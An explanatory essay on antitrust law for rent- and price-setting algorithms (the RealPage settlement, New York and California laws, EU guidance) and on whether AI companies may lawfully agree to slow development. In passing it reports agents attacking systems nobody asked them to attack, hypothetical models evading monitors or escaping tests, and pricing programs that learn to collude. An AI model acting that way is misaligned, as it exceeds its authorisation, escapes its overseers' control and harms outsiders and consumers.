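There is little agreement on how such software has affected prices. A lawyer for RealPage, the largest US supplier of rent-setting software for apartment buildings, told reporters that its use of data had lowered rents and reduced vacancies. Prosecutors pointed to a landlord that had raised its rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting the software, according to ProPublica, the news organisation whose 2022 investigation set off the lawsuits. One landlord is weak evidence, since rents may have been rising anyway. Testing either claim would require a comparison with similar buildings without the software.

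### The RealPage settlement

The US government sued RealPage in August 2024, added six large landlords to the case in January 2025, and settled with RealPage that November. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) alleges that two of RealPage's programs used landlords' confidential records of applications, leases, renewals and occupancy to recommend rents to their competitors. It also alleges that the programs would not recommend a rent below a floor calculated from competitors' data, but could recommend one above the corresponding ceiling.

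The settlement changes how the software may use data:

- **Calculating a rent.** The software may use only public data and the landlord's own, with two narrow exceptions. A building with too little history may borrow data from one in a different metropolitan area, and RealPage may make limited use of surveys from before 30 September 2024.
- **Training the models.** RealPage may still use competitors' confidential data if they are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in force. Its three current models may not pick out effects in areas smaller than a state, and new ones may not pick out any area within the country.

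RealPage must also let rents fall below the floor by the same percentage as they may rise above the ceiling, and each landlord chooses that percentage. The company may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or host discussions among them about pricing strategy. A monitor will check on the company for three years. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

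A judge approved the settlement in May 2026, as Dixon (2026) reported in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*. RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing. WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina was continuing its own case. Tenants have separately reached 26 settlements with landlords, worth $141.8 million, according to the law firm Patterson Belknap in *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026).

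Common Dreams reported that Lee Hepner of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against monopolies, called the deal a "sham settlement" because landlords can fix prices with public data too. *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reported that the government told the court the deal fully resolves the problem. Hepner is right that collusion doesn't require private data. The programs of Calvano and colleagues kept prices high although each knew only what both had charged in the previous period. Landlords who agree to fix rents using public listings would still break the law after the settlement. But the settlement leaves room for landlords to take their rents from one program that reads everyone's listings, and without the pooled data, an agreement between them would be harder to prove.

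### New laws in California, New York and Europe

California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers algorithms that use public data as well as those that use confidential data. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend, align, stabilise, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. The statute prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm only as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or while coercing someone else to adopt its prices. It also makes it easier to sue under the state's competition law, because plaintiffs must make an agreement plausible but needn't allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. A case like the one in Las Vegas might get further under this rule, although its plaintiffs would still have to allege an agreement between the hotels or coercion.

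New York went further, but only for housing. Its law, which took effect in December 2025, prohibits landlords from setting rents on the recommendation of software that performs a "coordinating function", which broadly means collecting data from several landlords and using them to recommend rents or other terms. It also prohibits supplying such software. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains in *New York Restricts Use of Algorithms in Setting Residential Rents* that landlords who agree not to compete could already be breaking state law, so the new statute adds a specific ban on the software.

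RealPage challenged New York's law as a limit on free speech, and on 29 September 2026 Judge Valerie Caproni blocked the provision on landlords while the case continues. According to Devlin's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, she held that a recommended rent is commercial speech even though software produces it. A state may restrict such speech only if the restriction reasonably fits its purpose. She found that RealPage was likely to show that New York's ban lacks this fit, but called the decision a "close call". New York's attorney general has asked her to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*. If the reasoning stands, it will be legally safer for states to ban agreements than advice.

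The European Commission has relied on existing law. Under its 2023 guidelines on horizontal cooperation agreements (agreements between competitors), a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm, just as it is for an employee or an outside consultant working under its control. Competitors who deliberately use a common algorithm to coordinate their behaviour are normally running a cartel, whatever the market conditions. The guidelines also include shared tools among the ways competitors can exchange sensitive information indirectly. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement instead of taking the risks of competition. But a firm may still observe its rivals and adapt to them on its own.

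### Programs that collude without an agreement

These measures mostly target a shared supplier, shared data or some understanding between competitors. The programs that Calvano and colleagues tested had none of these. Two hotels could each train such a program in good faith and end up with collusive prices without agreeing to anything.

US law has long tolerated tacit collusion between people, partly because courts have no good remedy for it. The legal scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a judge can't sensibly order a seller to set its prices as if its rivals would not respond. Joseph Harrington, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks software changes this. In *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), he points out that courts look for communication between sellers because they can't see the strategies in sellers' heads. A program's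 strategy can be inspected, and a court can order the program's owner to replace it.

Harrington therefore proposed prohibiting certain pricing algorithms, in particular those that reward a rival for keeping its price high and punish it for a cut. To find out which features to ban, researchers would run learning programs in simulated markets and compare the pricing rules of those that end up colluding with the rules of those that end up competing. They would then check whether banning the suspect features lowers prices. Calvano, Harrington and colleagues added in *Protecting Consumers from Collusive Prices Due to AI* (2020) that authorities could test a firm's program under controlled conditions. An authority that had seized a hotel's program could feed it a rival's price cut and watch how it responds, much as the researchers did in their simulations.

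Such a ban would be hard to enforce because a competitive program also cuts its price when a rival does. To tell punishment from competition, the authority would have to show that the program cut its price further, or for longer, than the firm's immediate profit justified. That requires estimates of costs and demand, which the firm would dispute. The ban would also miss high prices that don't depend on punishment, like those Asker and colleagues found.

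An authority might miss collusion if it tested one hotel's pricing program against a simulated rival. The programs studied by Calvano and colleagues mostly stopped colluding when they were paired with a new one, so a program that colludes with a neighbouring hotel's program might behave fairly competitively in the test. The authority would need the neighbour's program too, with both in the state they were in at the time of the suspected collusion. A language model is even harder to test, because the authority would also have to reproduce its instructions and the information it had received.

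Firms would also need to know in advance which software they may use. A program that is lawful on the day a hotel installs it may learn a prohibited response months later, and the hotel might not notice. A large chain could afford to keep checking, but the owner of a small motel might go back to setting rates by hand. Guests could then lose the discounts the software would have offered on quiet nights.

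## AI companies agreeing to slow down: public benefit or cartel?

The hotel cases depend on whether competitors agreed to anything. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies openly argued that their companies should cooperate on slowing down, rather than on prices. When rivals agree to hold back better products, customers usually lose, and competition law treats such a deal much like price fixing. But a slower pace might protect people from a dangerous technology, including people who never use it.

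### The proposals and the lawsuit

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

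The essay proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The second step requires cooperation between competitors, and Amodei wrote that some forms of this cooperation were "legally challenging". According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he asked the US government in the essay to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

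Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported the proposals that day. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an exemption. The next day its policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

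On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their competing products more slowly, making the subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages and a court order to stop the alleged agreement. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they do not object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

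### What the subscribers must prove

The subscribers have to show that the companies agreed, that the agreement unreasonably restrained competition, and that it harmed them. Their evidence of an agreement is almost entirely public statements. According to Stan, they treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, and they cite no internal documents or confidential witnesses.

But a statement of support isn't an agreement. Altman could post online that a slowdown is wise without committing OpenAI to anything. The statements would be stronger evidence of one if each company had promised to slow down on condition that the others did. Anthropic came close to this earlier in the year. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes an essay in which the company's Anthropic Institute said it expected Anthropic to slow down or pause if other leading developers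 verifiably did the same. That is at most an invitation, which another company would still have to accept. The joint work that OpenAI confirmed may help the subscribers more if the companies compared release dates, which could restrain competition, rather than safety tests, which would not.

The subscribers also argue that the companies' request for a waiver shows they knew they were coordinating. This argument seems weak, because a careful company would also ask before agreeing to anything. The subscribers also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies asked the government to support a global slowdown. But since 1961 the Supreme Court has let competitors lobby together, even for laws that would restrict competition, so the lobbying cannot itself make the companies liable.

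To show a loss, the subscribers would need evidence that the agreement delayed models or made them worse. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers accept that each company may slow down on its own. In November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. If Anthropic decided this alone, the delay is lawful, even if the company hoped that others would follow. If they do follow, a court would have to decide whether the companies made a deal or each slowed down because they shared the same fear. This is the same problem as with the two petrol stations whose owners can read each other's signs.

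### Two possible pacts

Whether cooperation on safety is legal depends heavily on what the companies promise. Suppose four leading developers make one of two pacts. In the warning pact, they tell one another within three days whenever a model in testing evades its monitors or attacks outside systems, and explain how they noticed and what stopped it. In the delay pact, they promise to spend six months on safety tests and, during that time, not to release any model more capable than their current best.

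| Outsiders | Warning pact | Delay pact |
|---|---|---|
| Paying users | Get safer products, but companies may compete less on safety | Wait six months for better models, but face less risk |
| Smaller developers | Gain if they receive the warnings, fall behind if they don't | Gain time to catch up, unless the pact binds them or shuts them out |
| Wider public | Gains protection, unless members use the pact to keep incidents quiet | Gains protection if members use the time well, but waits longer for benefits such as new medicines |

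Either pact could help or harm each group. Much depends on details such as who may join and who else sees the warnings.

### The rule of reason

A US judge would first have to decide whether to weigh a pact's effects at all. Courts usually condemn agreements to limit output as readily as they condemn price fixing. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that a joint pause could fall under that rule, because competitors would be promising not to develop or release products. The warning pact contains no such promise, so a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, which has several steps:

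1. The plaintiff shows that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market, for example through higher prices, lower quality or fewer products.
2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the companies show that the agreement also has a benefit for competition.
3. If the companies succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive measure could reasonably achieve the same benefit.
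4. Some courts then weigh the remaining harm against the benefit. The Ninth Circuit, whose precedents bind the court in *Buist*, is one of them.

The warning pact would probably survive the first step, since each company can still release what it likes. The main danger is that warnings reveal commercial plans. If one company reports that its next model keeps escaping from tests, its rivals learn that the model will be late and that they don't need to hurry. An independent body could receive the warnings and remove names and dates before passing them on, which would keep most of the safety benefit.

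The delay pact would fail the first step if the four companies hold most of the market, because customers would get fewer new products. The companies would then have to show that the pact benefits competition, and safety may not count as such a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". The companies could argue instead that a disaster would destroy customers' trust and shrink the whole market. This argument is about the market, but a court might still see it as a restatement of the engineers' defence.

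At the third step, the subscribers could propose that each company delay its own models. The companies could reasonably reply that a careful company that stops alone just lets a less careful one take the lead. The subscribers would do better to propose a narrower pact. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work only on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and others pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This restricts the companies much less than a blanket delay, but one company's failed test still holds back another's product, and the auditor looks rather like the hub of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. Features such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties would make a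 pause reliable, but they would also make the agreement easier to prove.

### The four conditions in EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its examples include agreements to limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW about €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An agreement to delay better AI models would face the same objection. Article 101(3) allows a restrictive agreement if the companies can prove that it meets four conditions, and failing one of them is enough to lose:

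1. **It brings real gains**, in production, distribution, or technical or economic progress. Both pacts might do so by making models safer. For the delay pact, the companies would have to show what they can learn in six months that they couldn't learn while still releasing models.
2. **Consumers get a fair share of the gains.** Users benefit directly from the warning pact. Under the delay pact they pay the same for an older model, so the gain in safety has to make up for it.
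3. **It contains no unnecessary restrictions.** Companies need to describe the dangerous behaviour in order to warn each other, but they don't need to share launch dates. A delay for every new model is hard to justify if a delay for those that fail a test would do.
4. **It doesn't eliminate competition** in a substantial part of the market. Under the warning pact the companies still compete on everything that matters to customers. Under the delay pact they would still compete on price and service, but not on releasing a better model, which is probably what customers care about most. Six months might be acceptable where an indefinite delay would not.

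The warning pact restricts so little that it might not need the exception. The delay pact would probably fail the third condition unless the companies limited it to models that had failed a test, and even then the second condition would be difficult to meet.

### Whose safety counts?

Under European law, benefits to people outside the market have sometimes counted in an agreement's favor. In 1999 the European Commission approved an agreement among washing-machine makers to stop making their least efficient models. It estimated that the environmental benefit to society was more than seven times the extra cost to buyers, who would also save on electricity. Under the Commission's stricter 2023 guidelines, benefits to the wider public count only if the buyers are largely among the people who benefit and their own share makes up for what they lose.

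That last requirement could determine whether the delay pact is allowed. Suppose 50 million people pay for the companies' models, and the delay costs each of them $30 in lost improvements, or $1.5 billion in all. Suppose the delay also lowers the chance of a $500 billion accident from 2% to 1%. It then prevents $5 billion of expected damage, over three times what it costs the users. But if the users would suffer only a tenth of the damage, their share of the benefit is $0.5 billion, and they end up $1 billion worse off. Even if the delay removed the risk completely, it would save them only $1 billion, less than the $1.5 billion it costs them.

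A test that counts only effects on buyers therefore rejects a pact that a test counting effects on everyone would accept. In an ordinary cartel, buyers are the outsiders who need protection. When AI companies agree to slow down, a second group of outsiders, the public, may gain while buyers lose, and a law designed to protect buyers handles this badly. US law is even less accommodating if courts follow the engineers' case and refuse to consider safety at all.

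However, there are reasons not to widen the test. If the delay lowers the risk by only 0.2 percentage points, it prevents $1 billion of expected damage and isn't worth its cost, even counting the effects on everyone. No court can measure such a small difference, and most of the evidence would come from the companies that want the pact. One of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that competition agencies lack the expertise to weigh benefits unrelated to competition, and that accepting one such benefit could lead to accepting many others.

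### Existing law, guidance or an exemption

The Chamber, a business lobby, had asked its panel of antitrust experts whether cooperation to slow the release of AI capabilities needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from the agencies. Some thought existing law was enough, and one of them suggested that a standard-setting body could handle safety under that law. Their view is persuasive for the warning pact but less so for the delay pact, which existing law might prohibit even if the pact did more good than harm.

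Those who want guidance worry mainly about legal risk. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies may avoid useful cooperation, such as joint testing, because they fear an investigation. Even a company that expects to win may not want to spend years in court facing triple damages. The agencies could issue guidance promising to judge honest safety research under the rule of reason. A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a particular plan. But neither assurance stops customers or state attorneys general from suing.

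The agencies have been slow to provide guidance. At the end of 2024 they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They opened an inquiry into replacing them in February 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury reported that they extended the deadline for comments to 21 May. Several submissions asked for protection for safety work. In July, according to *The Prompt* (2026), a U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel asked the agencies to restore "safe harbors", kinds of cooperation they promise not to challenge, and the Chamber's November panel was still asking for guidance on AI.

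An exemption from Congress would protect companies more firmly than an agency could, because Congress, unlike an agency, can bind the courts. It would also be easier to abuse. Amodei's September essay asked only for a narrow waiver, but by October the requests seem to have grown. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. A waiver for conversations about safety might cover the warning pact but not the delay pact, while a broad exemption could cover both.

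Many critics suspect regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve itself rather than the public. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption want barriers that protect them from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). He was giving a personal view and did not name Anthropic. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose another structure for safety talks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown.

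A joint delay could suit the leaders, because it would save them the cost of racing one another and might preserve their order in the market. But it would also give developers outside the pact time to catch up, so a self-interested leader should want to bind or exclude them. The terms of a pact are therefore better evidence than its members' motives, which nobody can check. Suspicion is more justified if a pact has no end date, keeps its test results secret, or sets requirements that only large companies can afford. The warning pact would also look suspicious if its members refused to warn smaller developers.

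The EU's antitrust chief disagrees with the companies about competition, saying that it mitigates risk. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the official also raised the need to regulate AI companies, while a senior US official wanted to hear more about safety collaborations before judging them. Competition probably reduces some risks, since a business that fears its AI system will leak customer records can switch to a safer one. But the business has much less reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to harm strangers, and competition may push AI companies to take less care over that kind of risk.

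### When a government sets the limit

If a law required every leading developer to delay a model that failed a safety test, the companies would not need to agree with one another. Felstead notes that obeying a binding law is not a conspiracy. The law could also cover developers that would never join a pact, and legislators can weigh the safety of the whole public against the interests of paying users, which a court applying the Sherman Act may be unable to do. The legislation Amodei outlined in November, for example, would require risk assessments and outside testing, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though Amodei opposes a general pause.

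Without a law, the government's approval does not protect companies from antitrust liability. On 29 September AI companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence", which Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes as a set of voluntary commitments to internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. These commitments restrict competition very little, so they carry little legal risk. A joint delay would be riskier, even if the president had asked for it. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that oil companies could not excuse price fixing by showing that officials had known of it and tacitly approved.

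Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, also wants Congress to act, in her case because she distrusts the companies. ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) quotes her calling self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure". A legal limit would still make users wait for better models, and companies could lobby for terms that favour them. A rule requiring every developer to pay for a large team of auditors, for example, would cost the leading companies little but might drive a small competitor out of the market. Legislators could avoid some of these problems by applying the rule only to the most capable models, or by paying for the audits from public funds.
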